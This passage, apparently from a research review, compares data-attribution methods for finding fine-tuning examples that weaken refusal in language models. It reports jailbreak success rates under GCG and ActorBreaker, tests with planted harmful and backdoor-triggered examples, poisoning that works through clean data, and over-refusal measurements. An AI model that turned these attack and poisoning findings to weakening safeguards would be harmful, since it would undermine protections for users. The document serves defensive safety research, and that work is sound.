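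Scores based on hidden states, by contrast, tend to rank examples with long answers higher. The top 1,000 Alpaca examples that Li and colleagues selected with Llama 3 had answers averaging 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the bottom 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in Dolly, where brainstorming and open questions ranked high, and classification and questions about a supplied passage ranked low.

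Length may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that training on long, itemized answers works against refusal because refusals are usually brief. But in Wang and colleagues' test, ASR did not rise steadily with length, so length alone does not rank examples well. These papers don't compare either LARF or the compliance direction with fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest answers, so we can't tell how much of the two methods' success comes from detecting long answers.

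### Scores from one model, damage in another

Scores transfer between models reasonably well, at least at the top of the ranking. He et al. used Llama-2-7B-Chat to choose 100 Alpaca examples by representation similarity, then fine-tuned other models on them. The attack success rate was 57.0% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples, and 49.3% for Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%.

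Wang and colleagues tested transfer over the whole ranking. The attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily across the five slices in all five tests: Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B, the reverse, Qwen3-8B to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LoRA to training all the weights.

In one case, the bottom of the ranking transferred less well than the top. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly slices ranked with Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was 79.6% for the top slice and 28.0% for the bottom. With Llama's own scores, the rates were 79.8% and 4.7%. A developer who uses another model's scores can probably trust them more for finding dangerous examples than for identifying safe ones.

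### Why the two studies disagree about representation similarity

He and colleagues raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 13.0% to 71.0% on Alpaca by selecting examples with representation similarity, but Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of score was almost unrelated to damage. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the slice scored as lowest-risk did 16 points more damage than the slice scored as highest-risk. On Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, the difference was 22 points in the same direction.

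With one run per slice, the gap between two slices has a standard error of about 12 points, so neither reversal is convincing by itself. But the average gap over all six settings is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 5, which rules out a gap close to the 58 points in the earlier study.

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the studies tested different parts of the ranking. He et al. took the top 100 of about 52,000 Alpaca examples, or 0.2%. Wang et al. drew 5,000 examples, which would typically include only about ten of that top 100, mixed with 990 others in the top slice. A score that detects one damaging format can do very well on the first 100 examples but be useless for ranking the next 4,900.

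The models also differ, but that can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues included Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model from the earlier study, and the gap between its top and bottom slices was only 2.7 points on Dolly and 9.5 on Alpaca. When He and colleagues checked the bottom of the representation ranking on GSM8K, they also found a reversal.

Some of the poor results may come from how Wang and colleagues rebuilt the older methods. For LARF they used dot products, where the original used cosine similarities. For the two-sided gradient score they subtracted two sets of refusals at full weight from one set of harmful answers. If the shared part of the gradients is equally large in all three sets, it no longer cancels, and the score includes it with a minus sign. That would favor examples like Y over examples like X even if nothing specific to the refusals justified it.

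### What these scores would need to become safety values

None of these scores is in units of refusal, and even their sign can be misleading. He et al. report that fine-tuning on random Alpaca selections raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13.0%, although the selections' average gradient similarity to harmful answers was −0.04, which would suggest a slight protective effect.

The tests also measure only what a slice does when the model is fine-tuned on it alone, which is narrower than a safety value. This undervalues refusal demonstrations like C in the worked example, which have most of their effect alongside other examples.

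Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare their scores with Shapley values or datamodels from retraining. Kowal and colleagues say leave-one-out and Shapley values require prohibitive amounts of computation even for small models, which is true for individual examples but not for slices. Five slices have 31 nonempty combinations, and Wang and colleagues have already trained on each slice alone in each setting. Another 26 fine-tuning runs would give exact Shapley values for the slices, apart from training noise, and would show whether the slice that does the most damage alone still does the most when combined with others.

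## How well do the scores find harmful examples planted in a dataset?

Researchers often test attribution scores by mixing a few harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and checking whether those examples rank at the top. Representation similarity can find them almost perfectly when the rest of the dataset is ordinary conversation, but it does much worse when the dataset also contains refusals of harmful requests. In that case, a good content classifier, which labels each example as harmful or harmless based on its text, usually beats every attribution score.

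### Setting up and grading the test

In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 ordinary chats from UltraChat. They added harmful requests with harmful answers from one of three sources: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture with LoRA, scored every training example against a target set of 10 or 30 other harmful examples from the same source, and ranked the examples by score.

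They graded each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. As a developer reads down the ranking, precision is the share of examples read so far that are harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful examples found so far. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision values at each harmful example. If a dataset has two harmful examples, ranked first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the fourth, so the AUPRC is about 0.75.

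A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC of about the share of examples that are harmful, which is less than 0.01 here. When harmful examples are rare, ranking some ordinary examples above them lowers AUPRC much more than AUROC. If 100 ordinary conversations ranked above all 97 ToxicChat examples and the other 9,900 ranked below them, AUROC would be 0.99 but AUPRC would be 0.30. AUPRC is the better guide for a developer, who would have to read 100 ordinary conversations before reaching a harmful one.

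### A label is not an effect

In this test, AUPRC measures how well a score detects the labels that researchers assigned, not whether it matches the size of an example's effect on refusal. In the worked example, the harmless answers A and B each have a Shapley value of −14.2 points. An accurate safety value would rank them among the most damaging examples, but a planted-data test would count both as false alarms.

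Harmful examples can also do very different amounts of damage. When Jiao and colleagues added the 66 XSTest-response examples, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B on similar requests rose from 62% to 86%. Adding the 70 JailbreakBench examples raised it only from 56% to 60%. AUPRC counts both kinds of example equally.

Some harm comes from combinations of examples, which labels on individual examples don't capture. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned examples that may fail to teach a model a backdoor on their own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples contribute to the harm by showing the model which feature is the trigger, but a planted-data test would label them harmless.

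A test of whether the scores predict an example's effect on the model would compare examples that share a label. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) does this by sorting examples of wrong advice into tenths by attribution score and training a separate model on each tenth. The relationship between score and misalignment barely changed when the targets came from 22 questions instead of 44.

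### Adding refusals to the data

Jiao and colleagues also ran a harder version of their test, in which the training data included between 66 and 121 refusals of harmful requests. Developers often include such refusals to keep a model safe. The table gives the AUPRC for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three sources:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
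| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

LESS is a version of gradient similarity that first rescales each gradient the way Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales its updates. This reduces the influence of weights whose gradients are usually large. LESS then randomly projects the gradients into fewer dimensions and compares them by cosine similarity.

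The attribution scores do little to distinguish harmful answers from refusals. A method that ranked all the harmful requests first, but ordered those requests at random, would have an average AUPRC of about 0.47. Representation similarity does somewhat better than that, and all three gradient methods do worse.

The averages hide large differences between sources. Adding refusals to the data lowered LESS's AUPRC from 0.767 to 0.114 on JailbreakBench but raised it from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest-response. Adding harmless examples to a fixed ranking can't raise AUPRC, so the improvement must come from changes in the scores, probably because the model had also trained on the refusals. On JailbreakBench, if the only error were ranking all 100 refusals above all 70 harmful answers, AUPRC would still be about 0.24, so ordinary conversations must also have outranked some of the harmful answers.

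### How a refusal gets the wrong sign

A refusal of a request for malware shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer to the same request. A score that depends mainly on these features will rate the refusal as very similar to a harmful target set. Since similarity to harmful targets should predict a negative safety value, the refusal will appear to weaken safety when it probably strengthens it.

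This error is worse than a noisy estimate because it could lead a developer to delete some of the data that protect the model. The refusal demonstration C has a Shapley value of +18.3 points, but a score with this error could rank it among the first examples to remove.

The two-sided score that He and colleagues used is a likely remedy. It subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers. The target sets in this benchmark contained only harmful examples, so the results don't show how well a two-sided score would work.

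WildGuard has an advantage here because its developers trained it to judge separately whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. With refusals in the data, two other classifiers did worse than WildGuard. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.253, and ShieldGemma, a small classifier from Google, scored 0.483.

WildGuard scored above 0.92 on two of the three sources, where representation similarity scored below 0.65. On the third, ToxicChat with refusals, representation similarity scored 0.602 and WildGuard scored 0.551. However, a method that recognized the harmful requests and guessed about the answers would score about 0.61 on that source, so representation similarity may not have distinguished harmful answers from refusals at all.

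### Why influence functions did worse

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a smaller test that favored representation similarity even more strongly. They mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary ones from Alpaca, fine-tuned two chat models with LoRA, and traced harmful replies back to the training data. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating influence functions. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

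| Method | Top example is harmful, 20 ordinary examples | Top example is harmful, 230 ordinary examples | Harmful share of top 20, 230 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 51.3% |

With 230 ordinary examples in the dataset, a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time. Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but about half of its top 20 were harmless. For Mistral-7B, only 16.1% of the top 20 were harmful. These results are good enough for finding a single harmful example, but someone trying to clean the dataset would miss most of the harmful data.

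Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian has few directions with substantial curvature, adding the damping constant makes its inverse nearly proportional to the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to a gradient dot product, which would explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product performed about equally well. But damping has this effect only in directions where the curvature is small compared with the constant. The large benefit of the curvature correction in *LoRIF* shows that the argument doesn't apply to every influence estimate.

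They also suspect that fine-tuned models have not properly converged, although the influence formula requires convergence. The accuracy of gradient-based scores went up and down as training continued, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in weights may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and fine-tuning on ordinary examples both moved the weights a distance of 0.13, but the harmful examples raised ASR from 0.24% to 90.95%, while with the ordinary ones it reached only 0.48%. This shows that distance is a poor measure of damage. The result is weaker evidence against influence functions, which also account for the direction of the change by multiplying it by the target's gradient.

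Gradient size may explain more of the failure. A success rate of 0.1% is far below the 8% expected by chance, so the dot product must have systematically ranked ordinary examples too high. This could happen if a few short answers had such large gradients that they ranked at the top for almost every target. The results from Jiao and colleagues fit this explanation. Cosine similarity, which removes differences in size, beat the dot product on average for all three models. On Llama-3.2-1B without refusals, switching from the dot product to cosine similarity raised AUPRC from 0.550 to 0.686, while adding the EK-FAC curvature correction to the dot product raised it only to 0.609.

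### Combining hidden states with their gradients

The same four researchers later proposed a method called RepT. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compute a signature for each training example and each harmful test reply:

1. Run the model on the text and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. This shows how that state would have to change to make the recorded response more likely.
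3. Join the two lists of numbers, and compare signatures by cosine similarity.

Both lists come from a single layer, usually the one where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next. The gradient has only a few thousand numbers because it is for a hidden state, not the weights.

They mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 from a cleaned version of Alpaca, fine-tuned three models and traced harmful test examples back to the training data. These are the AUPRC figures:

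| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| Influence function | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |

For every model, at least 96.6% of RepT's 250 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with at most 29.2% for LESS. On Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.37 hours, while the influence function took about 20 hours.

These results are impressive, but they come from the easy version of the test, in which the ordinary examples include no refusals. The comparison leaves out content classifiers and includes representation similarity only as a component of RepT. In the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, representation similarity alone scored 0.989 without refusals and 0.585 with them, so a score near 1 on the easy test is weak evidence that a method will do well on the hard one.

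RepT might work better on refusals. "I'm sorry" and the opening of a harmful answer require different changes to the hidden state, even when the request is the same, and the gradient half of the signature could capture that difference. Running RepT on data with refusals would test this with little compute.

RepT also scored almost perfectly on a backdoor test in which the poisoned prompts began with the token "TY", while LESS scored at most 0.113. The clean and poisoned examples were otherwise very similar, so topic similarity can't explain RepT's success. But the trigger is visible in the text, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt could easily encode whether it was there.

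### What the scores cost

Jiao and colleagues report the compute needed for a separate task, choosing 10,000 of 200,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Selection and training together take 6 times as much compute as the fine-tuning run alone with representation similarity, and 11 times as much with LESS or plain gradient similarity. Despite the extra compute, selecting data by gradient similarity gave lower average accuracy than random selection on all three target tests.

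Scoring takes more compute than training because the methods score 20 times as many examples as the model then trains on. With LoRA, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so two rounds of training on 10,000 examples take about as much as 40,000 forward passes. Representation similarity needs 200,000 forward passes, and gradient similarity needs the equivalent of 400,000. Scoring only the 10,000 examples already chosen for training would add about 25% to the training compute with representation similarity, or 50% with gradient similarity.

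Methods that correct for curvature take much more compute than gradient similarity. In the planted-data test on Llama-3.2-1B, gradient similarity took 1.25 GPU-hours, DataInf took 10 and EK-FAC took 12, while fine-tuning took about 4. Jiao and colleagues could not scale DataInf or EK-FAC to the 8-billion-parameter model, so their AUPRC results for that model don't include influence functions.

### Using a classifier to choose the targets

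Attribution can also build on the harmful examples a classifier finds. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, use Llama Guard to flag fewer than 200 suspicious examples in the training data and have people check them. The confirmed harmful examples become the target set. Their method, DABUF, then ranks the whole dataset by gradient similarity to those targets, using the same kind of score as LESS, and removes the top 100.

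They tested it on about 41,600 UltraChat conversations, with refusals included. Among the top 100 examples, each method found this many of the planted ones:

| Method | ToxicChat (97 planted) | XSTest-response (65 planted) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 57 |
| WildGuard | 46 | 59 |
| DABUF with Llama-3-8B | 51 | 57 |

DABUF found 18 more ToxicChat examples than Llama Guard, the classifier that supplied its targets, but no more XSTest-response examples. Some of the gain on ToxicChat may be artificial, because the targets come from the same training set that DABUF searches, and an example is always most similar to itself. Pan and colleagues note that XSTest-response resembles the classifiers' training data, which could explain why the classifiers did so well on it.

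Attribution has a clearer advantage when no suitable classifier exists. Pan and colleagues planted 150 gender-biased pairs of biographies and occupations among 10,000 ordinary ones. DABUF reached an AUPRC of 0.474 with Llama-3-8B and 0.530 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.089 for a general-purpose text embedding. A developer who discovers an unfamiliar weakness in refusal might similarly have a few examples of the problem but no classifier.

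### Better detection, but not a safer model

As a check on practical value, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, using the version of the data without refusals. These are the ASR results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| With planted examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
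| 30 removed by representation similarity | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

LESS gave the safest model in all three columns, although its AUPRC on the same data was 0.627, compared with 0.989 for representation similarity. It also gave the lowest ASR of the four methods in all three columns for each of the two smaller models, so it did best in all nine comparisons. If all four methods were equally good, LESS would do this about once in 260,000 tries.

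One possible explanation is that LESS finds the harmful examples with the largest effects. Another is that it removes some ordinary conversations that weaken refusal, which AUPRC would count as mistakes. In either case, a gradient score would contain information about effects that the planted-data test doesn't measure.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. The ToxicChat figures after removal are all lower than the 32.0% for a model that never saw the planted examples, even though at least 67 of the 97 planted examples were still in the data. Noise between training runs could easily produce this result. The percentages are also consistent with small test sets of only 10 prompts for XSTest-response and 30 for each of the other sources, with five replies to each prompt.

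Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the data included refusals. WildGuard had the higher AUPRC on XSTest-response, 0.859 against 0.741 for DABUF with Llama-3-8B, but removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest reduced ASR to 5%, compared with 15% for WildGuard's top 100. The test had only 20 prompts, so the difference is two prompts. DABUF gave the lowest ASR in all four combinations of model and source, which is stronger evidence than any single gap.

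### How much depends on surface resemblance?

The best evidence that surface resemblance inflates these results comes from changing the target answers. Jiao and colleagues normally used harmful answers from the same source as the planted examples. When they instead used harmful replies from the fine-tuned Pythia-1B itself, the AUPRC for LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response, no better than chance in either case. A developer investigating a real failure would usually start with the model's own replies, so the standard test may greatly overstate how well these scores work in practice.

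Gradient similarity can work even when a model writes the targets. In the insecure-code test by Reddy and colleagues, the fine-tuned models wrote them, and the scores separated insecure from secure examples clearly for Mistral but only slightly for Qwen. Surface resemblance could help less here than in any of the tests with UltraChat or Alpaca, because the secure examples closely match the insecure ones in form and neither group resembles the harmful replies. But half of the examples were insecure, so a separation as weak as Qwen's would be of little use for finding a few dozen harmful examples among 10,000.

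Similar texts can influence each other, so surface resemblance isn't always misleading. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared influence scores with BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and weights rare ones more heavily. For OLMo2-1B and a pool of 100,000 documents, the two methods had 11% of their top 100 documents in common, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Without the curvature correction, the overlap was 1%. Better influence estimates therefore agreed more with word overlap, though most of the top documents still differed.

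Two methods can both find the planted examples and still disagree about the ordinary ones. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Agreement between gradient, representation and word-overlap scores was low overall and varied with the task. A planted-data test can't determine which method is right about the ordinary examples, because it gives them all the same label.

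No published benchmark seems to have tested Shapley values or datamodels on harmful examples planted in a chat model's fine-tuning data. In the closest recent work, Song and colleagues used Shapley-style scores to find mistakes in human preference data rather than planted harmful examples. Repairing or removing the flagged records and retraining improved a reward model's accuracy by 0.5% to 0.6%.

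A small version of the missing test would take a manageable amount of compute. A developer could divide the data from the harder benchmark into ten groups, with the harmful answers in one group and the refusals in another. Computing exact Shapley values for the groups would take 1,023 fine-tuning runs. Jiao and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on all the data, so the total would be at most about 4,100 GPU-hours. The results would show whether the refusals have positive value in the same mixture where similarity scores wrongly flag them as harmful.

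## Does refusal change as predicted when scored examples are removed or reweighted?

A safety value predicts how much a model would refuse if an example were missing, so the most direct test is to remove the examples that a method scores as harmful, retrain, and measure refusal again. Several groups ran this test in 2026, with conflicting results. In one study, removing examples selected by gradient similarity made four models harder to jailbreak. In another, removing or upweighting examples selected by influence score changed refusal no more predictably than choosing examples at random.

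All these studies change large groups of examples, because measuring one example's effect would take far too many runs. If G is the selected group and R is a random group of the same size, the benefit of the selection is

v(N without G) − v(N without R)

The random group is necessary because losing any large part of the data can change refusal.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on the selected examples by a number α. Removal is the case α = 0, while α = 1 leaves the examples unchanged and α = 2 counts them twice. An influence score estimates the slope of refusal with respect to α at α = 1, so it predicts that removing an example and counting it twice will have opposite effects.

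The direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. In the worked example, removing the near-duplicates A and B raises refusal by 15 points. The sum of their Shapley values predicts a rise of 28 points, and the sum of their leave-one-out effects predicts a rise of 10. Both predictions are in the right direction, and the studies below test only direction.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

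Reddy and colleagues ran the largest test. They scored the examples in Tulu 3 with SimpleLoRIF, their compressed form of gradient similarity, and removed the 20% (about 188,000 of 939,000) that most resembled unsafe replies. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

Four models were fine-tuned on SafeTulu and on the full Tulu 3 dataset, using three random seeds for each. Three other versions of Tulu 3 were made by removing 20% of the examples. The removed examples were chosen at random for the first version, by a Qwen judge model's lowest safety ratings for the second, and by the two-sided gradient score from He and colleagues for the third.

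Their main safety test was GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts it over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with the standard error in parentheses:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% (0.7) | 38.0% (1.5) | 48.3% (0.3) | 11.7% (0.3) |
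| Random removal | 52.0% (2.1) | 40.0% (0.6) | 48.0% (1.0) | 9.7% (0.7) |
| Judge model | 47.3% (1.2) | 39.0% (1.6) | 46.3% (2.3) | 8.7% (0.7) |
| Two-sided gradients | 46.3% (2.6) | 35.3% (2.0) | 49.0% (1.2) | 9.3% (0.7) |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% (1.5) | 30.3% (0.3) | 41.3% (2.4) | 7.0% (0.6) |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for all four models. If the five datasets were equally good, that would happen about once in 625 tries.

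The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. Qwen's ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7%. Random removal is a fairer comparison than the full dataset, and ASR was lower with SafeTulu than with random removal by 15.0 points for Qwen, 9.7 for the small Llama, 6.7 for Olmo and 2.7 for the large Llama.

SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with harmless questions and leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns. It beat random removal by 2.7 to 6.0 points, a smaller margin than under GCG for the three small models but a larger one for the large Llama. The models didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything, since scores on a test of over-refusal differed by less than 4 points between SafeTulu and the full dataset for every model, and neither was consistently higher.

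The two-sided gradient score did surprisingly little, given that subtracting similarity to refusals helped a great deal in the tests by He and colleagues. But the two methods here differ in several ways. SimpleLoRIF compares each example with the nearest cluster of unsafe replies and uses the whole text, whereas the older method uses only the first ten tokens of the response. The comparison also replaced the refusals in the older method's second target set with safe replies, which need not be refusals.

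These results support the ranking only for large groups of examples. Qwen's 15-point advantage over random removal averages 0.00008 points per removed example.

### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data they removed for the small Llama model:

| Share removed | ASR, judge model | ASR, SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
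| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

As more of the examples SimpleLoRIF ranked highest were removed, the attack success rate (ASR) fell until 20% of the data was gone, then rose by 8.7 points between 20% and 40%. A good ranking should produce this pattern, because the top examples weaken refusal and some lower-ranked ones support it. Part of the rise may also come from losing so much data. Removing a random 20% raised this model's ASR by 2 points, but the table has no random removal at 40% for comparison.

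A developer can't tell from the scores alone where to stop. If the scores were true safety values, the stopping point would be where their sign changes, but here the developer has to find it by retraining.

The filter also removed many examples that probably protect refusal. It removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41% from WildGuardMix, two safety collections that include refusals of harmful requests. One removed example is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. This looks like the wrong-sign error from the planted-data tests, where similarity scores ranked refusals as harmful.

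ASR fell even though the filter removed some refusals, perhaps because about 60% of each collection remained and refusal demonstrations are partly redundant. The drop might have been larger if the filter had kept all the refusals. Retraining with the refusals restored and the other filtered examples still removed would test this.

Some of the other removed examples are harder to explain. In one set of math problems, removed examples contained Python error messages 1.71 times as often as kept ones. Reddy and colleagues suggest that failed tool use may weaken refusal, but they stress that this is only a correlation. They propose removing only the examples with error messages and retraining to measure their effect on refusal directly.

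### Reweighting by influence score

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes a stricter test, because it covers both ends of the ranking and both directions of reweighting. The experiment fine-tuned OLMo2-7B on 64,000 examples from a version of Tulu 3. It then used EK-FAC influence functions to estimate how each training example affected the probability of the refusals in a target set of 300 harmful prompts with refusals.

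They then selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. The "supposedly helpful" examples are those predicted to add refusal, and the "supposedly harmful" ones are those predicted to subtract it. For each group, they either removed the examples or counted them twice. The table gives the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model handled safely, which was 84.1% with the original data:

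| Examples | Removed | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly harmful | 82.5% (predicted to rise) | 86.3% (predicted to fall) |
| Supposedly helpful | 82.5% (predicted to fall) | 81.6% (predicted to rise) |
| Random | 80.6% | 85.3% |

Three of the four predictions were wrong. Removing examples from opposite ends of the ranking also gave the same result.

These changes are small, however. The percentages are consistent with a test of 320 prompts, in which case the fall to 82.5% is a change of five prompts and the rise to 86.3% is a change of seven. The scores had no detectable relationship with the effects of reweighting, and the changes are too small to conclude that the scores have the wrong sign.

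The paper's other tests of harmful requests support that reading. The average score across five benchmarks was 0.6 points higher after removing supposedly harmful examples than after removing supposedly helpful ones. It was 1.4 points lower when the helpful examples were counted twice than when the harmful ones were. If the examples had been scored accurately, both differences would have been clearly positive.

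The paper's main experiments concern abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Removing or upweighting examples again had inconsistent effects across four models. Changing more examples or using a larger weight didn't make the effects more consistent, so the failure on refusal is unlikely to be due to noise in one table.

### Rewriting the same examples

The researchers then kept the prompts of the selected examples and replaced the responses. In one version, the new response was a refusal. In the other, it was a sentence agreeing to help. This had much larger effects:

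| New response | Examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | None | 84.1% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Refusal | Supposedly harmful | 83.8% | 83.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | Supposedly helpful | 85.9% | 88.0% | 25.2% |
| Refusal | Random | 84.4% | 79.5% | 50.4% |
| Agreement | Supposedly harmful | 58.4% | 47.1% | 42.0% |
| Agreement | Supposedly helpful | 41.6% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
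| Agreement | Random | 63.1% | 34.6% | 44.4% |

WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in disguise, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. A higher score is better on all three.

Writing refusals into the supposedly helpful examples raised the WildJailbreak score by 8.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for random examples. It also lowered the XSTest score from 51.6% to 25.2%, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* attributes to over-refusal.

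Over-refusal can't fully explain the low XSTest scores, because the score also fell to 25.2% when the same examples taught agreement. One of the agreement sentences, "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request," contains no answer, so the model may have learned to promise help without giving any. The same problem could exaggerate the damage on HarmBench if the judge counts an empty promise as harmful compliance.

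The success of rewriting doesn't show that influence scores measure the safety value of examples. A safety value applies to an example's existing prompt and response, and changing the response creates a different example. The scores do seem to identify prompts for which the choice between refusing and answering matters, so changing the responses to those prompts teaches the model more than changing responses at random.

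The sign of an example's influence score adds little information. In the abstention experiments, the examples with the highest and lowest scores were both unusually likely to involve unanswerable questions. When the researchers chose which examples to rewrite for a one-billion-parameter model, ranking them by the absolute size of their influence worked nearly as well as ranking them by signed value. A developer could use these scores to choose examples to review, but could not rely on them to decide which to delete.

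Reweighting may have failed for several reasons. Influence functions describe the effect of a very small change in weight, but removing 1,600 examples is a large change. Other safety examples in Tulu 3 may have made the removed ones redundant. The paper also compares only the direction of each change with the prediction, so if the scores predicted a change of half a point, this test could not have detected it.

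### Filtering seven behaviors

In a post from July 2026, Rosser and Lee report that removing the examples that seem to teach a behavior often barely changes it. They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet been through fine-tuning and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. They then studied seven behaviors:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
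- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every example for each behavior in four ways. They used EK-FAC and a probe, a simple classifier they trained to recognize the behavior from the model's activations. They also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations on each example with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behavior, and they had a judge model read every example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples by each score, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random.

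Removing the examples that scored highest for refusal made the model refuse less, and the probe and the judge worked best. Refusal was the exception, since for most behaviors no method clearly beat random removal. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases about feelings being valid, yet removing the top-scoring 10% didn't make the model use such phrases less often.

Rosser and Lee also tested whether adding refusal examples increases refusal. A model trained only on coding problems showed no increase in refusal. When they added the top 25% of refusal examples to the coding data, refusal returned. This is good evidence that those examples as a group have a positive safety value.

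They suggest two reasons why filtering did little to reduce the other behaviors. Every example may teach a little of the behavior, so no small group of examples is responsible for it. Or the model may already have learned the behavior as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. The coding-only model supports either explanation, because it also showed the other behaviors, though some less strongly.

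Neither explanation is complete. Tests suggested that the model learned both to refuse and to validate feelings during fine-tuning, but only refusal was easy to filter out. The model's earlier training had also included Tulu 3, which overlaps with the fine-tuning data. Filtering worked somewhat better when the test was repeated for two behaviors from an earlier stage of the model.

In the original experiment, removing bold formatting from training examples didn't reduce the model's use of bold. One reader of the post tried a quick replication with Claude and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it. In that replication, the model used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, and it didn't test refusal.

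The quality of the fine-tuned model is a more relevant concern for refusal. Only 49% of its replies were usable as answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model, so some of the fall in refusal after filtering could reflect less coherent replies.

### A test with known bad examples

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The financial advice makes a model give harmful replies on unrelated subjects. They then removed half of the data by each method:

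| Method | Risky examples left | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC left fewer risky examples in the data than the activation method, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned replies. EK-FAC may have missed the most damaging examples, or the difference may be training noise. Either way, it barely improved on random removal, even though the cause of the misalignment was known and made up half the data. This makes its failure in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* less surprising.

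### Removing examples that cause over-refusal

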